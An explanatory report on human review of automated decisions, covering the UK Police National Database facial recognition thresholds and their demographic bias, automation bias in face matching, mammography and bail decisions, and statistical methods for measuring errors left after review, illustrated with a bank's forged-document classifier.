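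When staff are limited, where a case should go depends on what else is in the queue. A system that routes each case separately will overload the best reviewer. Alves and colleagues found this fault in earlier methods and tried to correct it for fraud teams. The best routing can also be hard to compute. Muric and Minton cite a 2023 proof that finding the best combination of a simple linear classifier and a deferral rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large instance of the problem in a reasonable time.

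Getting the data is likely to be a bigger obstacle for a bank. To estimate how often each reviewer wrongly refuses foreign licences, the bank needs to know the true status of people whose cases that reviewer decided, but it rarely learns this for people it refused. It could give reviewers test documents, but they may treat those differently from real ones.

### The Police National Database

British police faced a real choice of this kind in 2024. They use the Police National Database to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software lists the candidates whose similarity scores are above a threshold, and officers review the list. Nobody sees a face that scores below the threshold, so this threshold works like the lower of the bank's two. There is no upper threshold, because the software never makes the identification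 by itself.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the database's algorithm, which is made by Cognitec. The Home Office had commissioned the test from the laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory used photographs, including selfies, phone pictures and custody-style portraits, of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. The volunteer was in the collection in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

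With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the person isn't there at all, and all of those are wrong. Out of every 1,000 searches of each kind, thresholds changed the results as follows:

| Threshold | Person in the collection: searches that return them | Person not in the collection: searches that return someone else |
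|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |

The laboratory then broke the results down by ethnicity and sex. It compared correct matches at 0.9, where there were no false ones, and false matches at 0.8, where there were enough to compare:

| Volunteers | Correct match returned at 0.9 | False match returned at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
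| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% |

For women and men together, the correct match rate at a threshold of 0.9 was 97.9% for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers, and all three differences were statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was significantly lower for White volunteers (0.04%) than for Asian (4.0%) or Black volunteers (5.5%). Women had a higher false match rate than men overall (3.8% against 1.5%) because of the results for Black women. Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men, but the difference was not statistically significant. The false match rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

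The threshold therefore determines whether the groups differ more in their rate of false matches or of correct ones. At 0.8, the rate of correct matches was nearly the same for all six groups, between 98.6% and 99.6%, but the rate of false matches varied widely. At 0.9, there were no false matches, but the rate of correct matches varied more between groups. For these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, since no group had more than 1.2% false matches or less than 95% correct ones. But most of the photographs were of good quality, and the laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold for other kinds of image.

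A false match usually harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the searches followed the mix of people whom police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests in its data. They would be 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.7, compared with 4% without a threshold. Raising the threshold makes false matches more unequal across groups, but also rarer for every group.

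*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold after learning of the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At the roughly 25,000 searches a month that the Home Office has since reported, the number with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained, and the council went back to the old threshold.

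The higher threshold didn't last long, though accounts of the dates differ. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the council reversed its decision the month after raising the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, summarising a 2026 report by the policing inspectorate for England and Wales, says the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. Both accounts can be right if some weeks passed between the first warning about bias and the change of threshold.

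In documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey, the council accepted that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but objected to its "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them results of limited benefit. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who speaks for the council on the subject, defended the reversal in a statement reprinted in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access To Deeply Flawed Facial Recognition Tech*. She said the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

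Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that false matches also waste police time. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, complained of secrecy, saying it heard of the bias only in late November 2025 despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

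The fall from 56% to 14% is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. A possible match may be the wrong person, so the figure doesn't show how many offenders the police failed to identify. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of correct matches. The much larger fall in practice could mean that most of the lost leads were false, because the real database is about a hundred times the size of the test collection and gives every search more chances to find a lookalike. The fall could also mean that blurred CCTV pictures push many correct matches below the higher threshold. Biometric Update reports that both false positives and successful matches fell, but gives no numbers for either. The police could have found out how many of the lost leads were correct by checking a sample against cases they had since solved.

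The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a correct match rate of over 99% at the police's operational setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, based on the laboratory's results. If the current threshold is in that range, the false match rate on the test images would be 2.7% or more. Wilding and Boffey's statement that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women also fits the results at 0.8. The ratio is very uncertain because the rate for white women is based on very few false matches, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

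The Home Office defends the system on the grounds that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must both compare the faces and look for other evidence before acting. Under the bank's formula, a low threshold is reasonable if reviews cost little and reviewers reject nearly all the false candidates, or if little harm comes to the people they fail to reject. But the laboratory didn't test the officers, and the inspectorate later found that investigators didn't always look for other evidence before acting. Wilding and Boffey report that forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectorate couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any.

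A better algorithm would make the choice easier. The Home Office has bought one from the company Idemia and planned to begin operational testing in early 2026. It says the police can use the algorithm at settings where there are no significant differences between demographic groups. In its response to the inspectorate's report, the campaign group Big Brother Watch said police were still using the old algorithm, at settings where it was more likely to misidentify women, Asian people and Black people.

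## How seeing the score changes the reviewer's judgement

The Home Office's defence of a low threshold relies on officers judging the faces for themselves. But officers know that the software has already picked out each face, just as the bank's reviewers know that the classifier has flagged each document they open.

Reviewers follow the software when it is wrong and miss what it misses, which are the two forms of automation bias. They also overrule it when it is right. These errors have different causes, so a measure that reduces one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

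### Following a wrong label

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked paid volunteers in Maryland to rate, on a seven-point scale, how sure they were that each of 12 difficult pairs of face photographs showed the same person. A control group of 120 saw only the faces. Another 223 also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

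| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, offers two explanations. It assumes that each pair gives the viewer an impression of similarity, and that the viewer answers "same" when the impression is stronger than some internal cut-off, the criterion. A label could distract people, so that they tell the pairs apart less well, or it could move the criterion. Let $H$ be the share of same-person pairs judged "same", $F$ the share of different-person pairs judged "same", and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

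$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well people tell the pairs apart, and $c$ measures how much similarity they demand before answering "same". With the "same person" label, $z(0.72)$ is 0.58 and $z(0.25)$ is −0.67, so $d'$ is about 1.26 and $c$ about 0.05. With the "different people" label, $d'$ is about 1.37 and $c$ about 0.27. Only the difference in $c$ is outside the margin of error. The volunteers could still tell the pairs apart, but they needed less similarity to answer "same" after reading that someone else had given that answer.

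An earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that distraction was the cause instead. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that the experiment used a fictitious algorithm that was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest, and that people followed its labels even when told to ignore them. If Howard and colleagues are right about the criterion, telling reviewers to look more carefully may not help much either.

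Compared with no label, "same person" lowered $c$ by about 0.11, a fairly small shift. Suppose the bank's reviewers would refuse 20% of genuine documents and pass 10% of forgeries if they didn't know the classifier's verdict. If seeing the flag moved their criterion by the same amount, they would refuse about 23% of genuine documents and pass about 8% of forgeries. Across the 293 flags, they would refuse roughly six more honest people and catch one or two more forgeries.

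A reviewer who learns that an accurate classifier has flagged a document should need less further evidence to refuse it, so moving the criterion isn't a mistake in itself. In this experiment, however, people moved their criterion even though the labels were uninformative.

Participants also shifted their judgements by almost the same amount whether they were told the earlier decision came from a person or a computer, although 18% said they didn't trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said the same of computers. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be deference to any earlier decision. A colleague's note in the bank's file could influence a second reviewer just as a score does.

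The algorithm's influence seems to grow as the task gets harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decision affected people more when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar effect in its title. Reviewers with blurred photographs and a long queue are probably more easily influenced than the Maryland volunteers, who had no time limit.

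### Missing what the software missed

Automation bias can also lead reviewers to miss what the software fails to flag. Evidence for this comes mainly from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), in the radiology trade press, describes a study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten professional readers interpreted mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion of cancer. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) on those 14 fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

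Eye tracking showed that readers scrutinised these cases slightly less. They fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences look too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points. Perhaps readers still looked at many of the tumours but judged them harmless because the tool hadn't marked them, which would resemble the change of criterion in the face-matching experiment.

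The same redirection of attention can help when the software marks the right place. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, a Radiological Society of North America news item on a 2025 study, reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* adds that they spent less time on the rest of the breast. Whether this shift helps or harms overall depends on how often the software misses a cancer. The Nottingham test can't show the overall effect in ordinary screening, because the share of cancers its tool missed, 14 of 40, resulted from how the cases were chosen.

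At the bank, a reviewer can make this kind of error within a flagged document. If the software highlights the portrait, the reviewer may clear the portrait and miss an altered date of birth.

Chen's team advises suppliers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can often dismiss false alarms. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. But extra marks also slowed readers, whose median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

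Reviewers also miss a larger share of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people looked for pairs of photographs that showed two different people. They missed 25% of these mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

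The bank's classifier partly protects its reviewers from this, since 32% of flagged documents are forged, compared with 1% of all applications. The protection disappears if the bank also asks people to spot-check documents that the classifier passed. Only about one in 1,900 of those is forged, so a reviewer could work for months without seeing a forgery and might well miss one when it appeared.

### Overruling software that was right

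Mueller and colleagues showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatches, along with the output of a real face-recognition system. The system was right on every pair, and the researchers told participants that its accuracy on similar tests was above 99.9%. Participants did better with the system's help, but none scored 100% because they frequently overruled it.

In the half of the study that measured attitudes to AI, people's trust in AI was unrelated to how far they followed the system. People who did better on their own gained a larger share of the improvement open to them when the system helped.

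Carragher and Hancock had found the same weakness when the software did make errors. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, they report that software helped people match faces, but that people using it consistently did worse than the software alone. Participants failed to correct many of its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions.

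A simple calculation shows how demanding the reviewer's job is when software is good. Suppose the software is right in a share $A$ of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share $h$ of its wrong outputs and a share $k$ of its right ones. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if $h(1-A) > kA$, or

$$\frac{h}{k} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

When the software is right 90% of the time, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. At 99.9% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 999, which few people could achieve with photographs of strangers.

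Review is much more likely to help with the bank's queue, because only 95 of the 293 flags are right. It reduces the number of mistakes if $h/k$ is above 95/198, or 0.48. A reviewer who clears 80% of the genuine documents and 10% of the forgeries has a ratio of 8, and corrects about 158 wrong flags while introducing nine or ten new errors. The same person could therefore reduce errors when reviewing a classifier's flags but add them when confirming the matches of an excellent face-recognition system.

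That comparison counts all mistakes equally. At the costs used earlier, 2,000 for an accepted forgery and 50 for a wrongly refused customer, the reviewer saves about 7,900 by clearing those 158 people and loses 19,000 by passing the forgeries. If a wrong refusal cost 1,000 instead, clearing the same people would save about 158,000, far more than the forgeries cost.

To do better than the software, reviewers have to make different mistakes from it. In Mueller and colleagues' study, people's ratings of how similar two faces looked correlated at about 0.5 with the system's scores on matching pairs, so some of the same pairs were difficult for both. But making different mistakes isn't enough. Carragher and Hancock also tested software that erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people got right unaided, and participants still often failed to correct the errors.

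Frequent false alarms could make reviewers dismiss correct flags too. Howard and colleagues predict something like this for travel checks. Most failures to match a traveller have an innocent explanation, so staff may get into the habit of explaining them away and overruling the software. Howard and colleagues didn't test this prediction, but the bank's figures show how the habit could form. Of the 123 documents that scored around 0.90, only 10 are forged. A reviewer who opens ten of them has about a 43% chance of finding no forgeries, and may wrongly conclude that the score is useless.

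### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also accept some advice more readily because of whom it concerns, which researchers call selective adherence. In two experiments using predictions of teachers' performance, participants showed no general automation bias when a prediction contradicted other evidence. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

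At the bank, this could mean that reviewers clear most wrong flags on domestic passports but uphold similar wrong flags on foreign ones. The bank would then refuse honest holders of foreign passports more often than honest holders of domestic ones, even if the classifier's error rates were the same for both groups. The reviewers' average rate of agreement with the classifier wouldn't show this difference.

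Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried to counter bias of this kind. They asked 48 laypeople to grant or deny parole based on profiles derived from real US criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a simulated AI recommendation, and 32 with both a simulated recommendation and a simulated chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points to 17 and then 11.

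Most, and perhaps all, of that improvement could come from the number of decisions participants made. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap but ignored its direction, so chance errors don't cancel out. These errors are larger when someone makes only four decisions about each group. Unbiased participants with a 60% chance of being right on each decision would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The team ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the uneven numbers of decisions didn't matter, but the reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

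The experiment is more informative about plain deference. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with half of them. Participants agreed with 59%, or 57% when they also saw the chart, and the difference between the two was not significant. The recommendations therefore influenced participants somewhat even though they contained no useful information, and the warning about bias did little to reduce that influence.

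### Laypeople and professionals

Most of the face-matching volunteers were members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained reviewers might be better at resisting a wrong score because they know their material and the consequences of a mistake. Mueller and colleagues think that security staff, who know how serious it is to miss a false identity, could be less biased than their participants, and they recommend testing police and border officers.

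Radiologists are the professionals whose response to AI suggestions has been studied most, and their training hasn't made them immune to being swayed. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

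| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right after a wrong suggestion. The size of the fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers had no comparison with unaided reading, so the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder. The early run of correct suggestions may also have encouraged radiologists to trust a system that was then wrong nearly a third of the time.

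The Nottingham study included a comparison with unaided reading. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study, reports that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience. In a separate experiment in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

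The 2025 study that recorded radiologists' gaze, however, found no such harm overall. In that study, 12 radiologists with 4 to 32 years of screening experience read 150 mammograms (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Sensitivity was 81.7% unaided and 87.2% with AI, which Diagnostic Imaging calls comparable, and reading time hardly changed. The results probably differ from Nottingham's because the cases were different. Researchers studying how people respond to errors need many errors, so their results overstate the harm a good tool would do in routine use.

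All these radiology results come from test sessions in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release someone after an arrest or require cash bail first. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores a person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime and leads to a recommendation. The researchers randomized whether the judge saw the assessment in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

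In the trial, as at the bank, nobody could tell which refusals were wrong, because nobody can observe what a person on cash bail would have done after an unconditional release. Randomisation still makes it possible to measure how seeing the score changes the number of wrong refusals. Suppose the bank hid the score on a random half of 2,000 flagged applications. Each half would contain about the same number of honest applicants. If reviewers accepted 540 of them without the score and 500 with it, then seeing the score led reviewers to refuse about 40 more honest applicants, though the bank couldn't identify them.

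The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2 points), but still went against it in more than a quarter of cases. The rate of wrong decisions didn't change significantly, and the judge didn't necessarily overrule the recommendations that should have been overruled. These are interim data, but they suggest a much weaker influence than in the mammography experiments. One possible reason is that the assessment uses only age and nine facts about criminal history, so a judge who knows more about the case has grounds to disagree.

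Following the assessment automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge alone was better than the assessment alone if an unnecessary bail requirement is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released. If it is less bad, their data don't show which was better.

The objection to laboratory work is therefore a strong reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the results from Nottingham suggest that professionals are still affected. None of these experiments tested people who examine identity documents for a living, which is the larger gap for the bank.

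### Whether showing the number helps

Reviewers could use a confidence score to decide when to be sceptical, which they can't do from the word "forged" alone. In comments published by RSNA, Dratsch suggests reducing automation bias by showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

Mueller and colleagues showed 54 participants a face-recognition system's similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 meant a match, and showed another 56 only the label "match" or "mismatch". Each participant rated a pair of faces, saw the system's output and rated the pair again. Both groups improved by about the same amount at telling matches from mismatches. But participants who saw the score changed their ratings less when it was close to 0.5, while those who saw only the label became more confident by about the same amount however close the score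 was to 0.5.

The group without scores also developed a stronger tendency to answer "match", which makes people miss someone using another person's passport. The tendency appeared even in their initial rating of each pair, before they had seen the system's output for it. They seem to have come to expect a match after dozens of pairs for which the system's output was "match". Asking reviewers to decide before they see each score may therefore not entirely remove its influence.

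This is reasonable but limited evidence for showing a score. The two groups took part in consecutive experiments, and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random. More importantly, the system made no errors, so the result can't show that a score helps people catch them. Carragher and Hancock used software that did make errors and found no extra benefit from showing the similarity score alongside the decision. However, their participants could answer only "same" or "different", so they couldn't express a small change in their judgement.

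A low score can also wrongly reassure a reviewer. In one healthy case from the Nottingham study, the tool marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something when reading unaided, but only two did so with the tool. The others may have taken the low scores to mean that nothing was wrong. That was useful here, but readers could interpret a low score on a real cancer in the same way.

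Adding an explanation to the score does not reliably improve the reviewer's judgement. Daish and colleagues summarise two earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations shown in addition to the AI's confidence could have no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted the AI's advice more readily when it was explained but were no more accurate.

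An uncorrected score can do more harm. A reviewer who doesn't know that a raw score of 0.90 means only an 8% chance of forgery at the bank may start from 90% and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Even a reviewer who adjusted perfectly would make bad decisions from the wrong starting point. Suppose the reviewer notices a reassuring detail that is three times as common in genuine documents as in forged ones. This should lower the chance of forgery from 8% to about 3%, but a reviewer who started from 90% would lower it only to 75%, because the odds would fall from 9:1 to 3:1.

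If the bank refuses applications with more than a 33% chance of forgery, the reviewer who believes the 90% figure needs evidence 18 times as common in genuine documents as in forged ones before accepting an application. An honest applicant's photograph of a passport may not contain anything that persuasive. The reviewer who starts from 8% would accept the same document without any reassuring detail.

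Even with a corrected score, the reviewer can misjudge the document, because this arithmetic assumes that their evidence is separate from the classifier's. If a blurred hologram raised the score and the reviewer then notices the blur, they may treat it as confirmation and count the same evidence twice. A calibrated score measures how suspicious the document is overall, but the reviewer also needs to know which features the score already reflects.

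## Calculating and measuring the error left after review

The bank can calculate its residual error from the classifier's own error rates and two rates for its reviewers: how often they clear a flagged forgery, and how often they refuse a flagged genuine document. Any effect the score has on reviewers changes the bank's decisions only through these two rates.

### The two formulas

Let $t$ be the share of forgeries that the classifier flags and $f$ the share of genuine documents that it flags. As before, $m$ is the share of forgeries that reviewers pass and $w$ is the share of genuine documents that they refuse, but here both shares count only flagged documents. A forger gets an account if the classifier misses the document, or if the classifier flags it and the reviewer passes it. The bank refuses an honest applicant only if the classifier flags the document and the reviewer refuses it.

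$$\text{final miss rate} = (1-t) + t\,m = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 14.5\%$$

$$\text{final false positive rate} = f\,w = 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.4\%$$

The bank therefore accepts about 14.5 of the 100 forgeries and refuses about 40 of the 9,900 genuine customers. If reviewers upheld half of the wrong flags instead of 20%, the bank would refuse 99 genuine customers.

The bank can get its miss rate below 5% only by having people check some unflagged applications. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, uses a combined approach in which unflagged cases remain eligible for ordinary review. Flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards, so in this simulation a flagged error that a reviewer fails to correct does more damage than an error the software fails to flag.

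Older police trials suggest that reviewers can uphold a large share of wrong flags. Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* describes trials of live facial recognition in 2018–19. Officers judged 33% to 100% of the software's matches credible, depending on the deployment, but the share that proved correct never exceeded 44%.

### Why the bank can't just multiply two error rates

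Suppose the bank tests its reviewers on an ordinary selection of genuine documents and they wrongly refuse 5%. Multiplying this by the classifier's 2% gives 0.1%, or about 10 honest customers refused. In the example, the number is 40, because reviewers refuse 20% of the genuine documents that the classifier flags.

The difference arises because many of the 198 wrongly flagged documents will be worn, badly photographed or of a rare type, which makes them harder for people to judge as well as for the classifier. Reviewers may also be slightly more willing to refuse a document because they know the classifier flagged it.

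Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe how to allow for this when doctors use two tests in sequence. Let $g$ be the reviewers' error rate on all genuine documents, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors and the classifier's on those documents. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = fg + \rho\sqrt{f(1-f)\,g(1-g)}$$

With $f = 0.02$ and $g = 0.05$, the bank refuses 10 honest customers if $\rho$ is 0, 40 if it is 0.1 and about 100 if it is 0.3. Even a weak correlation has a large effect because both errors are rare, which makes the product of their rates tiny.

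Correlations of that size are realistic. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people being right and each model being right was 0.26 to 0.34. The bank would need the figure for genuine documents alone, which could be different. The models' correlations with each other were higher, at 0.66 to 0.84, so having a second model check the first would probably help less than having a person check it.

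For forgeries, the same dependence can help the bank. Reviewers see only the forgeries that the classifier caught, which are probably easier to spot, so they may wrongly clear fewer of them than a test on all kinds of forgery would predict. But if the bank pays people to look for forgeries among the unflagged applications, they will probably find fewer than their usual catch rate implies.

Fanshawe and colleagues give a medical example, a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers, and the second missed the same cancer as the first, so together they detected 90%. If the two tests' errors had been unrelated, together they should have detected 99%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the results for the 1,299 patients without cancer were also correlated.

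*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that treating two tests as independent is hard to justify unless they rely on different biology. For the bank, that would mean reading the passport's chip or asking the authority that issued the passport, instead of having someone look at the same photograph again. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece on police searches, likewise argues that having a person look at the same photographs does not provide independent evidence.

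The bank can also measure the dependence directly. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a paired-error audit that counts how often a doctor and a language model are both wrong about the same case. The paper hasn't yet tested the audit in a working clinic. Such an audit needs cases with known answers, and the organisation has to repeat it whenever the supplier updates the software.

### Errors that leave no record

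The bank can calculate its residual error in the example only because the true status of every document is given. In practice it would have to find its mistakes, and most of them are hard to see:

| Decision | Applications | Wrong decisions | How the bank might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a flag | 9,707 | 5 forgeries | A fraud loss |
| Flagged, then accepted | 168 | 9 or 10 forgeries | A fraud loss |
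| Flagged, then refused | 125 | 40 genuine documents | An appeal |

If the bank investigated only flagged applications, every forgery it knew about would be one the classifier had caught. It could easily conclude that the classifier catches 100% of forgeries.

The bank also rarely learns the true status of the applicants it refuses. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a consultant to a small lender. When the software and a loan officer disagreed, the repayment record could show who was right only if the officer had approved the loan.

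D'Amour adds that the mistakes a lender can see mostly hurt the lender, while those it can't see hurt the applicant. A lender that learns only from its own records will therefore notice when it is too lenient but not when it is too strict.

Statistics can't fully make up for the missing outcomes. Suppose a new classifier would accept 50 of the 125 people the bank refused. Anywhere from none to all 50 could be honest. The bank could try to narrow this range using accepted applicants with similar files, but a reviewer may have refused someone because of a suspicious phone call that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range in such cases. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing. Randomly hiding the score, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did,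 also leaves the error rates unknown, because it reveals only the difference between the rates with and without the score.

The bank is in a better position than a court deciding on bail, though, because a refused passport is already either forged or genuine, and the bank can often find out which by paying for a more thorough check.

### Random samples below the threshold

The bank can estimate how many forgeries the classifier misses by thoroughly checking the documents in a random sample of unflagged applications. Lawyers use similar samples to look for relevant documents that software has marked as irrelevant.

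Suppose the bank checks 300 unflagged documents and finds no forgeries. If a share $p$ of all unflagged documents were forged, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. More generally, if a check of $n$ cases finds no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials that report no side effects.

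One per cent of the 9,707 applications is 97 forgeries, about as many as the 95 the classifier flagged, so a clean sample of 300 can't rule out that the classifier misses half of all forgeries. The classifier actually missed 5 forgeries among the 9,707, and a sample of 300 has an 85% chance of containing none of them. The bank would have to check about 4,400 applications to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

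The bank can improve its chance of finding missed forgeries by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. If 4 of the 5 missed forgeries were among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged applications, a random sample of 300 from that group would have a 76% chance of including at least one. The bank should still check some low-scoring applications, because a new kind of forgery may get a very low score.

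The rule of three also assumes that the checkers find every forgery in the sample. If they find only half, the upper limit for a clean sample of 300 doubles to 2%. People tend to overlook rare cases, so the checkers may well miss some, and the bank would need a more reliable check than looking at the photograph again.

### Planted cases and blind second reviews

Random samples contain few forgeries, so the bank can add some of its own. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both approaches to evaluate an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers. Researchers checked 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. Checking flags couldn't show how many mistakes the tool had missed, so they also inserted 90 errors into papers, and the tool found 60% of them.

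At the bank, planted forgeries would test the classifier and the reviewers together, as long as the reviewers didn't know which cases were tests. If 14 of 100 got through, the true miss rate for forgeries like those would probably be between 9% and 22%. But the result may not apply to kinds of forgery the bank hasn't thought of. Planting 100 at once would raise the share of forgeries in the queue from 32% to 49%, which might make reviewers unusually alert. Planting a few each week would be less disruptive.

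The bank should also plant genuine documents, especially ones that the classifier wrongly flags. Since it knows that these are genuine, it can measure, without waiting for appeals, how often reviewers refuse honest applicants.

The bank can ask a second reviewer to judge the documents of real applicants it has refused, without seeing the score or the first decision. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a similar procedure for auditing medical AI. Its annotators don't see labels from the system or from an automated judge, and a senior reviewer re-examines a random 10% of the items not already selected for senior review.

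Its pilot study also shows the limits of second opinions. Ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Their agreement on whether the decision contained an error was only 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether the decision was unacceptable was 0.04. Deciding whether a passport is forged may be easier than judging a medical decision, but a second reviewer who disagrees with the first could still be wrong.

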